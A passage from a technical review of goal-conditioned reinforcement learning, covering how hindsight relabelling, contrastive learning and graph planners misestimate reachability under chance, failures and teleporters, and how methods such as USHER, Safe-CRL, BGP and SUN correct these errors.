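The agent may also take the action while aiming for other targets. Suppose the action leads to ten places equally often, and the agent tries it 100 times while aiming for each one. Then 100 of the 1,000 attempts end at g, and relabelling them adds 400 successes. The 100 original attempts at g include 10 successes, so the total is 410 successes in 500 samples, an estimate of 0.82.

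Bootstrapping doesn't remove the error. Suppose the agent must survive two steps to reach g, each with a 50% chance of failure. Of 100 attempts, 50 survive the first step and 25 reach g. Adding four relabelled copies of each trip gives 100 more samples for g, all from the 25 successful trips. The agent now survives the first step in 150 of 200 samples, and the second in 125 of 150. Bootstrapping multiplies these rates and estimates the probability of reaching g as 150/200 × 125/150 = 0.625, while the true probability is 0.25.

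The error can change which route the agent takes. Suppose the agent can choose between the one-step gamble and a 120-step route that always leads to g. With a discount of 0.99, the route has a value of 0.99¹²⁰ = 0.30. The gamble's true value is 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, but the estimator gives it a value of 0.354. The agent therefore gambles, and reaches g in 10% of episodes instead of all of them. It would make the same mistake if the certain route took anywhere from 104 to 230 steps.

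The harm depends on failure being permanent. If the agent could immediately retry a failed gamble, the gamble's true value would be 0.91, and the agent would be right to prefer it to the long route.

### Deterministic and stochastic environments

Blier and Ollivier (2021) prove in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* that hindsight relabelling is an unbiased form of Q-learning if the environment is deterministic and the agent can reach every target from every starting state. In a deterministic environment, the state and action fix the next state, so p in the formula above is always 0 or 1. Choosing the target afterwards changes which targets the estimator is trained on, but not how often an action appears to succeed. Blier and Ollivier note that this result covers many robotic control tasks, where relabelling works well in practice.

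The one-way door between rooms A and B violates the theorem's other condition. Relabelling never pairs a state in B with a target cell in A. Chance doesn't cause this gap, and the corrections below don't fix it.

Blier and Ollivier construct a counterexample for stochastic environments by taking any finite environment and adding one action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Relabelling treats every such jump as a successful trip to the state where the agent landed. With 50 states, the jump reaches a given target 2% of the time. But if the agent tries it equally often for every target and the program makes four relabelled copies of each attempt, about 80% of the samples for that target are successes.

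The theorem for this case shows that any fixed point of hindsight relabelling overestimates the value of the jump, for every target and every state where the agent is not yet frozen. A fixed point is a set of estimates at which the average update is zero, so further training would not remove the error. Blier and Ollivier report that, in practice, agents trained this way also learn to jump every time.

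Each update in their own method has two parts. One raises the estimate for the place where the agent already is. The other draws a target independently of what happened next and moves its estimate toward the discounted estimate at the next state, so failures appear as often as they really occur. The method is unbiased even when outcomes depend on chance, but its updates vary more than those of hindsight relabelling. In tests by Schramm and colleagues, estimates for visited states kept growing until training drew a target close to one of them, then fell back to zero and began growing again.

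### ARCHER and larger rewards for relabelled steps

Lanka and Wu (2018), in *ARCHER*, trace hindsight bias to the agent's policy. Relabelling assumes that the agent would have taken the same action if it had been aiming for the new target. They argue that it often would not have, so the relabelled data overstate the action's probability. To correct this, they make rewards on relabelled steps higher than rewards on original steps, which pushes the policy toward the relabelled actions. For example, if each step before arrival normally gives a reward of −1, a relabelled step might give −0.5.

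The experiments used a simulated two-jointed arm that reaches for a point and another that flicks a spinner to a marked position. Agents with larger relabelled rewards learned faster than agents with ordinary relabelling, although the latter eventually caught up in some experiments. The opposite weighting slowed learning.

This remedy does not correct the gamble's estimated value relative to that of a certain action. Suppose reaching g earns a reward of 1 on original samples and 2 on relabelled ones. The estimate for the one-step gamble becomes (10 × 1 + 40 × 2)/140 = 0.64. An action that always reaches g in one step gets (100 × 1 + 400 × 2)/500 = 1.8. The gamble's estimate is still 0.36 times that of the certain action, the same ratio as before.

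Lanka and Wu measured learning speed, and they randomised starting states and targets but not the outcomes of actions. Blier and Ollivier's theorem implies that chance causes no bias in a deterministic task where everything is reachable, so the method would have no such bias to correct. The faster learning therefore probably has another cause and is weak evidence that the method helps with risky targets.

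### USHER's importance weights

Schramm and colleagues keep relabelling but change how much each sample counts. Their estimator takes as inputs both the target the policy was pursuing and the target that determines the reward. Relabelling replaces only the reward target, so the estimator can learn how often an agent pursuing one target ends up at another.

Let f(g | s, a) be the probability that relabelling will pick g as the reward target after action a in state s. Let f(g | s′) be the same probability once the next state s′ is known. In full, both also depend on the policy's target and the number of steps left in the episode. By Bayes' rule, relabelled samples with target g contain the next state s′ too often by a factor of

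f(g | s′) / f(g | s, a).

For the one-step gamble, f(g | s, a) is 0.1. After a success, f(g | s′) is 1, so successes appear 10 times too often in the relabelled samples. After a failure, f(g | s′) is 0, so the relabelled samples contain no failures. Dividing by that factor of 10 would correct the successes, but reweighting cannot restore the missing failures.

Schramm and colleagues therefore draw a fraction α of the new targets at random, without regard to the trajectory, and take the rest from relabelling. Each sample then gets the weight

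W = f(g | s, a) / (α f(g | s, a) + (1 − α) f(g | s′)).

With α = 0.5, the calculation for target g is as follows.

| | Action reaches g | Action misses g |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples with a random target | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Share of relabelled samples | 1 | 0 |
| Share of the mixture | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Weight W | 0.18 | 2 |
| Share after weighting | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The weighted data give the true probability of 0.1. In practice, the agent must also learn f, which a second output of the same network estimates. Errors in this estimate of where the agent will end up produce errors in the weights.

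Large weights make training unstable, so Schramm and colleagues limit them to between 1/(1 + c) and 1 + c. They found that performance was best at c ≈ 0.3, which allows weights from 0.77 to 1.3, and that the limits caused negligible bias in most environments when c was above 1. Both weights in the table fall outside the 0.77 to 1.3 range. Limiting them to that range would give an estimate of 0.42, much closer to the unweighted 0.55 than to the true 0.1. A setting that performs well may therefore leave much of the bias uncorrected when a single step carries most of the risk.

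Schramm and colleagues also prove that separating the two targets can be enough by itself when targets are points in a continuous space. A trajectory almost never hits its intended point exactly, so relabelling almost never picks that point. The policy is guided by estimates for which both targets are equal, and these then depend only on original samples. They add the weights because training a neural network on some targets also changes its estimates for others, so biased estimates for other targets could still affect the estimates that guide the policy.

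Their tests compare ordinary relabelling with the weighted version:

| Test | Ordinary relabelling | USHER |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld with a short route through squares that may disable the robot | Takes the short, risky route | Takes the long, safe route |
| Random jump followed by freezing | Always jumps | Learns a successful policy |
| Car at a traffic light | Runs the red light | Waits |
| Simulated throwing robot, with a 50% chance of wind | 55% success | 75% success |
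| Simulated wheeled robot with a sometimes blocked shortcut | About 50% | Near 100% |
| The same task on a physical robot | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On three simulated arm tasks with no randomness, where ordinary relabelling has no such bias, the weighted version performed about as well as ordinary relabelling. This suggests that the weights do little harm to performance when there is no bias to correct, though they require about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update.

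The physical test adds little evidence. A difference of two successes in ten trials could easily be luck, and the robot replayed action sequences recorded in simulation and did not react to what happened. In the throwing task, the wind stays the same for a whole episode but the robot can't observe it, which breaks the Markov assumption. The weighted estimator underestimated its reward in this task, although the robot still threw more accurately.

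Schramm and colleagues also reject an earlier correction, Bias-Corrected HER, because its derivation assumes that the probability of the next state doesn't depend on the target. Relabelling breaks this assumption by choosing the target from the states reached later.

### Episodes that end in failure

Contrastive learning, which trains the estimator to recognise states that came later in the same trajectory, can overrate dangerous actions for a related reason. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which a fall or collision ends the episode. To find a positive example, the standard method draws a number of steps h with probability (1 − γ)γ^(h−1) and takes the state h steps ahead. No states exist after a failure, so the method chooses only among the states before it and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, which removes the information that the agent's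 future was short.

The main proposition of Li and colleagues gives the correct value as

Q(s, a, g) = Σₕ (1 − γ)γ^(h−1) · P(the agent is at g after h steps and has not yet failed).

The sum of these values over all targets is called the survival mass, Z(s, a). It is the probability that the agent is still running after a randomly drawn number of steps, and it equals 1 only if the agent never fails. The value for each target depends on staying there as well as reaching it, so an agent that reaches its target and then falls gets a low value.

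If a trajectory has L usable states before failure, their probabilities add up to 1 − γᴸ before rescaling. The standard method therefore multiplies the trajectory's contribution by

1 / (1 − γᴸ).

With γ = 0.99, this amplification factor is 1.6 when 100 states remain, 10.5 when 10 remain and 100 when one remains, so it is largest for the states closest to a failure. Because the factor is never below 1, the standard method can overestimate the value of reaching a target but not underestimate it.

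Suppose one action leads the agent through g at step 10 and then on a long, safe walk elsewhere, while another leads it through g at step 10 and into a fall at step 11. Both actions have a true value of 0.0091 for g, because both spend exactly one step there. The standard method assigns 0.0091 to the safe action but 0.096 to the one that ends in a fall. The example is deterministic, so the guarantee for relabelling in deterministic environments doesn't extend to contrastive learning with failures.

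Li and colleagues describe two consequences. Early in training, an unskilled robot falls often and fills its memory with short trajectories, and the amplified examples can then keep it repeating the behaviour that made it fall. A more skilled robot may rush to the target and fall or crash just afterwards.

Their method, Safe-CRL, makes two changes. It multiplies the training loss for each example by 1 − γᴸ, which cancels the amplification. The contrastive estimate still describes only where the agent goes while it survives, so Safe-CRL also adds log Z(s, a) to the score that the policy maximises. A small network learns Z from examples that record whether the agent had failed within a randomly drawn number of steps. This requires no safety information beyond whether an episode ended in failure.

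In 12 simulated navigation and walking tasks, Safe-CRL had a higher average time at the target and a higher average survival time than the standard method in every task. For the walking tasks, Li and colleagues had made the ground more slippery and weakened the humanoid robot's motors, so the tests favour a method that accounts for falls. They also measured how many episodes reached the target at least once. Some examples:

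| Task | Steps at the target, out of 1,000: standard | Safe-CRL | Episodes reaching the target: standard | Safe-CRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Goal | 277 | 684 | 87% | 81% |
| Ant Big Maze | 122 | 371 | 62% | 52% |
| Humanoid Goal | 22 | 266 | 61% | 79% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8 | 474 | 31% | 67% |

With Safe-CRL, the share of episodes reaching the target rose in seven tasks and fell in five, all five with the four-legged "ant" robot. Safe-CRL makes agents last longer, but it doesn't always make them more likely to reach the target. This trade may be worthwhile for a robot that must not fall, but if the robot only needs to reach the target once, the standard method did better in those five tasks.

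Most of the gain comes from adding log Z to the policy's score. In a smaller comparison on Humanoid Goal, the agent spent 14 steps at the target with the standard method, 28 with only the loss weighting, 289 with only log Z added, and 297 with both changes.

Safe-CRL can also be too optimistic about episodes that reach a time limit without a failure. If the program draws a number of steps that goes past the end of such an episode, it records the agent as having survived. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this can overestimate Z.

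### Random teleporters in a fixed dataset

An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset can't repeat a lucky trip to find out how often it works. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem in mazes with two teleporter entrances. Each entrance sends the agent to one of three exits at random, and some exits may leave it where it can't reach its target. A recording of a lucky teleport looks like a very short route, which Bae, Hwang and colleagues call a "path mirage".

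Their method, Branch-aware Graph Planning or BGP, builds a map of landmarks and plans a route between them. It first looks for places where recorded trajectories diverge. A neural network predicts the next five steps from each state, and the score of state sₜ adds up the uncertainty of these predictions:

U(sₜ) = Σ γˡ · H(yₜ₊ₗ | sₜ, earlier predictions), for l = 0 to 4.

H is the entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is, and y contains both the next action and the next state. BGP clusters the highest-scoring states and uses one real state from each cluster as a landmark.

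Because y includes the action, the score doesn't distinguish luck from the agents' choices. A state can score highly because the same action leads to different places, as at a teleporter, or because the recorded agents chose different turns, as at an ordinary junction.

BGP then calculates the cost of travelling from landmark i to landmark j for a particular target g. For landmark j, it collects every cluster that some recorded trajectory later reached from there. The cost is

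cost(i, j) = average of [d(k, g) − d(i, g)]₊,

where k ranges over states in those clusters, i over states around the starting landmark, and d is the estimated distance to g. The subscript plus sign conventionally means that negative differences count as 0. Suppose landmark i is 10 steps from g, and a teleporter at j has exits 2, 5 and 40 steps from g. If the exits count equally, the cost is (0 + 0 + 30)/3 = 10. If g is unreachable from the third exit, the distance there is infinite, so the cost is infinite and BGP removes the connection.

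BGP computes d by adding up short distances between landmarks instead of using the estimator to predict one long distance. It also trains the estimator and policy on short pieces of each trajectory. The program cuts a trajectory wherever it passes from one cluster to another, joins three consecutive pieces into a window, and draws both the training step and its target from the same window. This prevents a lucky teleport from making a target far beyond the exit look close to a state far before the entrance. But a window can still contain the teleport, so the planner has to account for that risk through the connection costs.

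Bae and colleagues compare BGP with several earlier methods. HIQL learns by bootstrapping and splits a trip into subgoals. QRL is the quasimetric method of Wang and colleagues, CRL is contrastive learning, and TMD combines the two. CGCIVL adds a conservative penalty for unconnected pairs of states and targets, and GAS plans on a graph without counting each landmark's possible outcomes. The scores are success rates in percent, averaged over five training runs. "Navigate" data contain long trips to targets, "stitch" data contain short pieces that the agent must combine, and "explore" data contain noisy wandering.

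| Robot and dataset | HIQL | QRL | CRL | TMD | CGCIVL | GAS | BGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, navigate | 42 | 35 | 53 | 27 | 29 | 39 | 90 |
| Ant, stitch | 36 | 17 | 24 | 29 | 36 | 39 | 92 |
| Ant, explore | 34 | 2 | 20 | 50 | 53 | 32 | 93 |
| Moving point, navigate | 18 | 4 | 45 | 28 | 28 | 17 | 99 |
| Moving point, stitch | 34 | 9 | 44 | 29 | 37 | 5.6 | 98 |

No earlier method scores above 53%. The moving point is easy to control, so the low scores suggest that choosing the route is the hard part. When Bae and colleagues kept the landmarks but switched the planner to ordinary estimated distances, it chose teleporters that looked like shortcuts and succeeded about 33% of the time on the routes they examined.

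Counting the possible outcomes of each connection contributes more to BGP's performance than segmented training or the choice of landmarks. On the ant's navigate and stitch data, the full method averaged 91%. The average fell to 84% without segmented training, to 69% with randomly chosen landmarks, and to 44% with ordinary connection weights, which don't include this count.

The BGP scores in the table come from the best settings found in a search. For the ant with navigate data, Bae and colleagues estimate that a single randomly chosen setting would score 65% on average, with a 95% interval from 12% to 88%. That average still exceeds the best earlier score of 53%, but the advantage is smaller and less certain than it appears in the table.

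### Routes that are merely uncertain

BGP keeps a connection with an uncertain outcome in the map if the agent can still reach the target from every possible outcome, because all the distances are then finite, though it may give the connection a longer distance. Bae and colleagues report that BGP keeps connections in large mazes without dead ends, and keeps teleporters when the agent needs them to reach a target.

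The formula is much stricter about dead ends. A dead end has an infinite distance to the target, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending up in one makes the average infinite. The Mount Everest example of Kolobov and colleagues has the same difficulty. If the only route to a target carries such a risk, applying the formula strictly removes the route and produces a false negative. The claim that BGP keeps necessary teleporters is therefore consistent with the formula only where no recorded outcome is a dead end for the target. The success rates are averages over five targets per maze, so they don't show how BGP handles a target that the agent can reach only by risking a dead end.

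Rare events in the dataset can make a risky route look safe or cause a real one to be left out. If the data contain only 10 trips through a teleporter with three equally likely exits, one of them a dead end, there is a 1.7% chance that no trip reached the dead end. BGP then treats the teleporter as safe. For camera images, humanoid robots and object manipulation, Bae and colleagues keep a connection only if the dataset contains at least 20 examples of it. This protects the map against noise in the learned representation, but it also removes any real connection that the recorded agents used fewer than 20 times.

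## When does exploration correct a wrong estimate, and when does it preserve it?

When an agent chooses its own targets, its estimates determine which attempts it makes, and so affect the data used to train those estimates. If it attempts a target because of a false positive, its failure is evidence against the estimate. But a false negative makes it less likely to attempt a target it could reach, so that error can last indefinitely. This asymmetry arises only when the estimates influence the choice of targets. If a user assigns the targets, a low estimate doesn't make the agent attempt a target less often.

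### How early failures remove reachable targets

Suppose an agent practises 80 targets and initially rates them all as reachable. 40 of them are impossible, and the agent reaches each of the others in half of its attempts. It permanently drops a target after two straight failures. After two attempts at each target, it has corrected all 40 false positives by dropping the impossible targets, but it has also dropped about 10 reachable ones (40 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10). These false negatives will persist because the agent never tries those targets again.

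If the success rate stays at one half, further practice makes this worse. Every target eventually produces two straight failures, after six attempts on average. After ten rounds of practice, only about 6 of the 40 reachable targets remain. A more patient rule loses fewer targets at the outset but spends more attempts on impossible ones:

| Straight failures before the agent drops a target | Reachable targets lost at the outset, out of 40 | Attempts spent on the 40 impossible targets |
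|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 80 |
| 3 | 5 | 120 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 200 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 400 |

Denrell and March named the general result the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then never sits on any stove lid again, even a cold one. A learner that avoids whatever turned out badly stops collecting information about an option after bad luck but keeps collecting it after good luck. Experience therefore corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates.

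### When a failed attempt corrects nothing

A failed attempt corrects an estimate only if the agent trains on that attempt with the target it missed. If hindsight relabelling replaces the target of every step, an agent in room B can fail 100 times to reach a cell in room A without producing any training examples for that cell.

Even when training keeps the missed target, one failure may barely lower the estimate. In the two-state room with γ = 0.99, a false value of 0.9 took about 2,200 updates per state to fall below 0.1. If training used each recorded step once, that would require 88 failed attempts of 50 steps each. Programs usually reuse recorded steps many times, which reduces the number of attempts needed, but the agent may keep pursuing the target until the estimate falls.

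Some methods train several estimators and send the agent to targets on which they disagree. Yang and colleagues point out that such an agent stops pursuing an unreachable target only after failing often enough for every estimator to rate the target as unreachable. Each failed attempt uses up an episode without producing new data.

### How a false negative can disappear

The 10 lost targets in the example stay lost because the agent stores a separate estimate for each target and its skill never changes. With a neural network, successes at neighbouring cells can raise the estimate for a cell the agent has stopped trying, and failures at those neighbours can lower it. If the policy improves, for example because the agent learns to open a door, bootstrapping can also raise the estimates for targets behind the door, provided training still samples them.

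The agent may also pass through a dropped target by accident, and hindsight relabelling then records the visit as a success. The chance of at least one accidental visit in 200 episodes is 87% if such visits happen in 1% of episodes, but only 2% if they happen in 0.01%. False negatives are therefore likely to last longest for targets that the agent can reach only through a deliberate sequence of actions.

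Nakamura and colleagues try to reduce this bias in contrastive learning. Their method, ViSA, draws an extra state from later in the same trajectory, favouring states near the end. It uses these states to regularise the estimator rather than counting them as more visits, which could overstate how easy they are to reach. Nakamura and colleagues report more accurate values for rarely visited targets in simulated and physical robot tasks. But the extra states come from recorded trajectories, so the method adds no examples of targets the agent has never reached.

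### When the agent's own data contain the wrong labels

Bootstrapping also weakens the correction of false positives. Suppose the agent overestimates its chance of reaching a target behind a locked door, and trying the door ends the episode in failure. The route to the door has four junctions, and at each one the agent continues toward the door half the time. In 160 episodes, it reaches the first junction 160 times but tries the door only about 10 times. Only those attempts produce labels that don't depend on another estimate. Until the estimates along the route have fallen, each update at the first junction copies a value that is still too high. Because all the estimates share weights, these updates can also raise the estimate at the door.

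An agent that learns directly from outcomes will try an overrated action, observe the result and lower its estimate. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this corrective feedback. Bootstrapping can prevent it, because the agent may try the same action and train on a label that contains the same error. The agent can then repeat the error many times before more data from the current policy corrects it.

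*DisCor* estimates an upper bound on the error in each recorded step's label and gives less weight to steps where that bound is high. In the example, the samples from the door would count most at first. As the estimate there became accurate, the labels at the fourth junction would improve and gain weight, and so on back to the first junction. Kumar and colleagues compare this to methods that handle noisy data by not training on doubtful labels.

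The reweighting needs some accurate labels. In the two-state room, both labels contain the same error, so giving one more weight than the other doesn't help. Reweighting also can't supply an attempt that the agent never made, so it doesn't by itself correct a false negative that keeps the agent away from a target.

### Choosing what to practise

An agent that explores by setting its own targets needs a rule for choosing them. Many methods favour novelty, for example by scoring a target g as 1/n(g), where n(g) is the number of times the agent has visited it. SUN, the method of Yang and colleagues, multiplies novelty by estimated reachability:

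SUN(g | s) = V(s, g) / n(g),

where V is the discounted value of reaching g from the present state s. The table compares the two scores for an agent in room B, using true values and γ = 0.99.

| Candidate target | Visits | True value | Novelty alone | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's present cell | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| A cell of B 20 steps away | 50 | 0.818 | 0.02 | 0.0164 |
| A cell of B 100 steps away | 20 | 0.366 | 0.05 | 0.0183 |
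| A cell of A | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

With novelty alone, the agent chooses the cell in A and fails. The failure leaves that cell's count at 2 while the counts in B rise, so the impossible target looks even more novel by comparison. With reachability alone, the agent chooses its current cell and stays there. With SUN, it chooses the cell 100 steps away.

Yang and colleagues prove that a target's SUN score is 0 if no available policy can reach it, however rarely the agent has visited it. The current state has a positive score, so an agent that includes it among the candidates never chooses an unreachable target. But the theorem concerns true values. In the table, a false value of 0.037 for the cell in A would be enough to give that cell the highest score. The theorem also doesn't rule out targets with a tiny chance of success, which only get a low score.

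Multiplying by an estimate can exclude reachable targets too. If the estimator wrongly gave the cell 100 steps away a value of 0.001, its score would be 0.00005. The cell 20 steps away would need more than 16,000 visits before its score fell that low. If the false value were exactly 0, the distant cell's score would stay at 0 however novel the cell was. SUN also draws its candidates from recorded states, which rules out nonexistent targets but means it can't propose a reachable state that the agent has never visited.

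Because learned values can be wrong, SUN compares the target's value at each step with its value at the state where the agent chose it. If the value has fallen, the agent picks another target. This can help when a random movement pushes the agent into a trap. But if the estimator wrongly gives the target a higher value from cells closer to the locked door, the value rises as the agent approaches the door, so the check doesn't make the agent switch targets.

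### How SUN performed

Yang and colleagues tested SUN in gridworlds, standard control problems and simulated robot tasks, with 20 training runs each. They compared it with two methods that use disagreement among several estimators. AdaGoal chooses the target with the greatest disagreement, while DISCOVER adds a multiple of the disagreement to the average estimated value. Coverage is the share of the target space the agent has visited, and entropy measures how evenly it spreads its visits. Both range from 0 to 1. The figures below are averages over training and across all environments except one with eight-dimensional targets.

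| Method | Coverage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| SUN | 0.860 | 0.891 |
| SUN, with one target per episode | 0.825 | 0.882 |
| AdaGoal | 0.787 | 0.851 |
| DISCOVER | 0.742 | 0.827 |
| Random actions | 0.402 | 0.705 |

In the two gridworlds with a known reachable set, weighting by reachability cut the selection of unreachable targets about eightfold compared with novelty alone. SUN still chose some unreachable targets early in training, as expected from the gap between true and learned values. The description of DISCOVER is less clear, because one figure caption calls its measure of reachability effective, but the text reports that it chose unreachable targets at a rate well above that of any version of SUN.

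The link between rejecting impossible targets and better coverage is indirect. In the gridworlds, all the compared methods eventually visited every reachable cell, so SUN's advantage was that it spread its visits more evenly. The larger coverage gains came from continuous tasks, where Yang and colleagues did not know the reachable set exactly. They also used a version of AdaGoal without the limit on estimated travel time that its original tabular form includes, so the comparison doesn't test that safeguard. In MountainCar, where the agent could reach all the targets, novelty alone was enough.

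Errors in the estimator may have helped SUN expand gradually. With true values and γ = 0.99, SUN would prefer a target with half as many visits as the present state if it were within about 69 steps. Yang and colleagues calculate that SUN would then mostly filter out unreachable targets and rank the rest by rarity. They attribute the finer balance between distance and novelty in their experiments to learned values that were too low for distant targets.

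Adding reachability and novelty instead of multiplying them gave similar but less consistent results, with a coverage of 0.841. As visit counts rise, the novelty term shrinks and the agent increasingly prefers easy targets. Bagaria and colleagues' Proto-Goals method (2023) applies the two criteria in sequence, first sampling rare candidates and then picking the one with the highest value. Yang and colleagues note that its preference for easy targets hurt performance until Bagaria and colleagues added a mechanism to counter it.

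### Discovering reachable states from the start outward

Theory offers a more cautious way to decide when to give up on a state. *Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs* (Lim and Auer, 2012) studies an agent that learns to navigate without external rewards. A state is L-controllable if some policy reaches it from the starting state in at most L steps on average. The agent can reset to the starting state from anywhere in one step.

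Lim and Auer showed that finding every L-controllable state can require an amount of exploration exponential in L, as *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues, 2020) recounts. Suppose the only other action at the start leads at random to one of ten cells, and all ten lead to the same hall. The agent always reaches the hall in 2 steps, but reaching one particular cell takes 19 steps on average, because the agent has to reset after each wrong outcome. With L = 3, the hall is therefore controllable, but none of the cells on the way to it are. The agent would have to learn what to do in cells that it can't revisit at will, and the number of these cells can grow exponentially with the number of layers of random branches.

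Lim and Auer therefore restricted the aim to incrementally L-controllable states, which the agent can reach by relying only on states it already controls. Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2023), in *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration*, give an equivalent definition in layers:

K₁ = {start}

Kⱼ₊₁ is the set of all states that some policy that resets whenever it leaves Kⱼ can reach from the start in at most L steps on average.

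The layers grow until another round adds nothing, and the final layer is the set the agent should discover. In the example, this set contains only the start. The definition excludes the hall, even though the agent could reach it every time, to limit how much exploration is needed.

The sample bound is the number of steps that guarantees, with high probability, a policy for every state in the set. S is the number of incrementally controllable states within a slightly larger radius, and Γ is the largest number of these states that a single action can lead to. A is the number of actions, and ε is the permitted relative error. The last column uses L = 10, S = 100, A = 4, Γ = 4 and ε = 0.1. The bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors, so the figures are useful only for comparison.

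| Result | Leading term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and Auer's algorithm, 2012 | L³SA/ε³ | 400 million |
| Tarbouriech and colleagues' algorithm, 2020 | L³ΓSA/ε² | 160 million |
| Chen and colleagues' algorithm, 2023 | LΓSA/ε² | 1.6 million |
| Lower bound for any algorithm, 2022 | LSA/ε² | 400,000 |

The first row follows Tarbouriech and colleagues' account of the 2012 theorem. Chen and colleagues include an extra factor of Γ in that bound and attribute the lower bound to Cai and colleagues. Lim and Auer's guarantee is also looser, because it only requires a policy that arrives in about L steps. When L is 10, the policy for a state 2 steps away could take 10 steps.

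These bounds depend on S and at most logarithmically on the total number of states, so an agent can ignore a huge unreachable region without testing each state in it. The algorithm of Tarbouriech and colleagues does this by computing an optimistic travel time for each candidate, roughly the shortest time consistent with its data. It stops searching when every candidate's optimistic time exceeds L.

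The same caution would help with the 40 reachable targets from the earlier example. To keep the chance of losing any of them at the outset below 5%, the agent would have to wait for ten straight failures instead of two before dropping a target.

The guarantees require that the agent can reset from every state, so one-way doors can't trap it. An agent locked in room B can always return to its start in A. The guarantees also assume that the agent can keep a separate record for each state. Tarbouriech and colleagues tested their algorithm on small artificial problems, and it found the controllable states faster than Lim and Auer's algorithm did. Neither the theory nor these tests show that an agent using a neural network would give up on states as carefully.

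### When an optimistic error helps

Optimism can be useful even when the estimates have no such guarantee. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, trained contrastive agents that pursued one distant target in every episode. The agents received no rewards, demonstrations or easier targets. Liu and colleagues had expected this to fail, because before the first success the estimator has no meaningful value for the target. Instead, the agents explored and eventually reached it in all four tasks:

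| Task | Random actions | Average episodes before the agent's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | No success in 600,000 episodes | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | No success in 600,000 episodes | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | No success in 600,000 episodes | 15,895 |
| Navigate a spiral maze | No success in 400,000 episodes | 11,724 |

In the robot-arm tasks, the agents first learned to move the arm, then to push the object and finally to pick it up. They succeeded more often than contrastive agents that practised a human-designed range of easy and hard targets. Exploration slowed once they reached the target reliably. Other learning methods rarely reached it under the same regime, except in the spiral maze, where one that used imagined subgoals reached it more often.

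Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, traced the exploration to the form of the estimator. It represents each state s by a vector ψ(s), and a state and action together by another vector φ(s, a). The estimate for target g is the inner product φ(s, a) · ψ(g), which is large when the vectors point in similar directions. If training makes φ(s, a) match the average vector of the states that follow, then choosing actions with high estimates amounts to maximising

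E[Σ γᵗ ψ(sₜ) · ψ(g)].

The agent therefore acts as if it were rewarded at each state for that state's similarity to the target. At first nearly all the vectors are alike, so almost every state looks similar to the target. This optimistic error leads the agent to states it has not yet explored.

If visited states are wrongly represented as similar to a target, failed attempts to reach that target remove the error. Contrastive training has to tell the visited states apart, and a component shared by all their vectors doesn't help. If each vector has length 1 and a component of 0.9 toward the target, only √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44 remains for the differences between states, so training shrinks the shared component. Bastankhah and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting with a fixed target vector, that the similarity of the visited states to an unseen target falls to zero. Unlike in bootstrapping,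 the correction works even though the missed target never appears as a training example. After a success, the target appears in the data, and the states along the successful route become more similar to it.

To test this, Bastankhah and colleagues gave an agent in a four-room gridworld an imaginary target, represented by a random vector. The states' vectors started close to it and gradually became perpendicular to it, beginning with the room that the agent visited first. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, states that the agent visited more often were less similar to the target before the first success and more similar afterwards. In both tests, the agent stored each state's vector in a table, so the effect doesn't depend on a neural network. When the researchers replaced the vectors with a separate number for each pair of state and target, learning took about 100 times as many samples.

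Bastankhah and colleagues compare this behaviour to R-MAX, an algorithm that assumes all unexplored states give the maximum reward and corrects that assumption as it visits them. R-MAX is proven to be efficient, but they have not proved this for the contrastive method. In the worst case, the agent might have to search every state before its optimism disappeared, though they did not see this in practice.

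An impossible target may still trap the agent. When Liu and colleagues assigned one in a maze, the agent seemed to head toward it and then got stuck, leaving many states unexplored. This result may differ from the imaginary-target test because the estimators differ. Bastankhah and colleagues fix the length of every vector, and their explanation relies on this constraint, which Liu and colleagues did not impose. A neural network may also represent a position inside a wall much like the free cells beside it, so the agent continues to be drawn to those cells.

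A later method uses no target. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji et al., 2026) rewards the agent directly for visiting states whose vectors have low similarity to those of the states that follow. The agent therefore seeks states whose futures the estimator cannot yet predict well, and it does not need a failed trip before it leaves a familiar area.

Bastankhah and colleagues also changed the estimates by hand. When they made a patch of one room look identical to the target, the agent often took a detour through the patch, even in episodes where it later reached the real target. When they gave a whole room vectors pointing away from the target, the agent avoided the room during training and testing and found other routes. They proposed this as a way to keep agents out of dangerous areas. The same change would keep an agent out of a useful room just as effectively, since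 an agent that stays out collects no evidence that the room is worth entering.

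## What happens when a planner relies on wrong estimates?

An agent that heads straight for its target depends only on the estimates for that target, but a planner builds its route from the lowest estimates among many pairs of states. A single false positive anywhere in its map can therefore spoil the route.

In graph planning, the nodes are states the agent has stored. The planner adds an edge from one node to another if the estimated distance is below a cut-off, and uses the estimate as the edge's length. To reach a distant target, the planner adds the agent's current state and the target to the graph. A shortest-path search, such as Dijkstra's algorithm, returns a list of waypoints, and the policy heads for each one in turn. Using waypoints helps because learned policies are usually much better at short trips than long ones.

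### Why a shortest-path search finds the errors

A graph of 1,000 states has 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 ordered pairs. If the estimator wrongly rates 0.01% of them as near, the graph contains about 100 false shortcuts, which are edges between states that the agent can't travel between in as few steps as the edge indicates.

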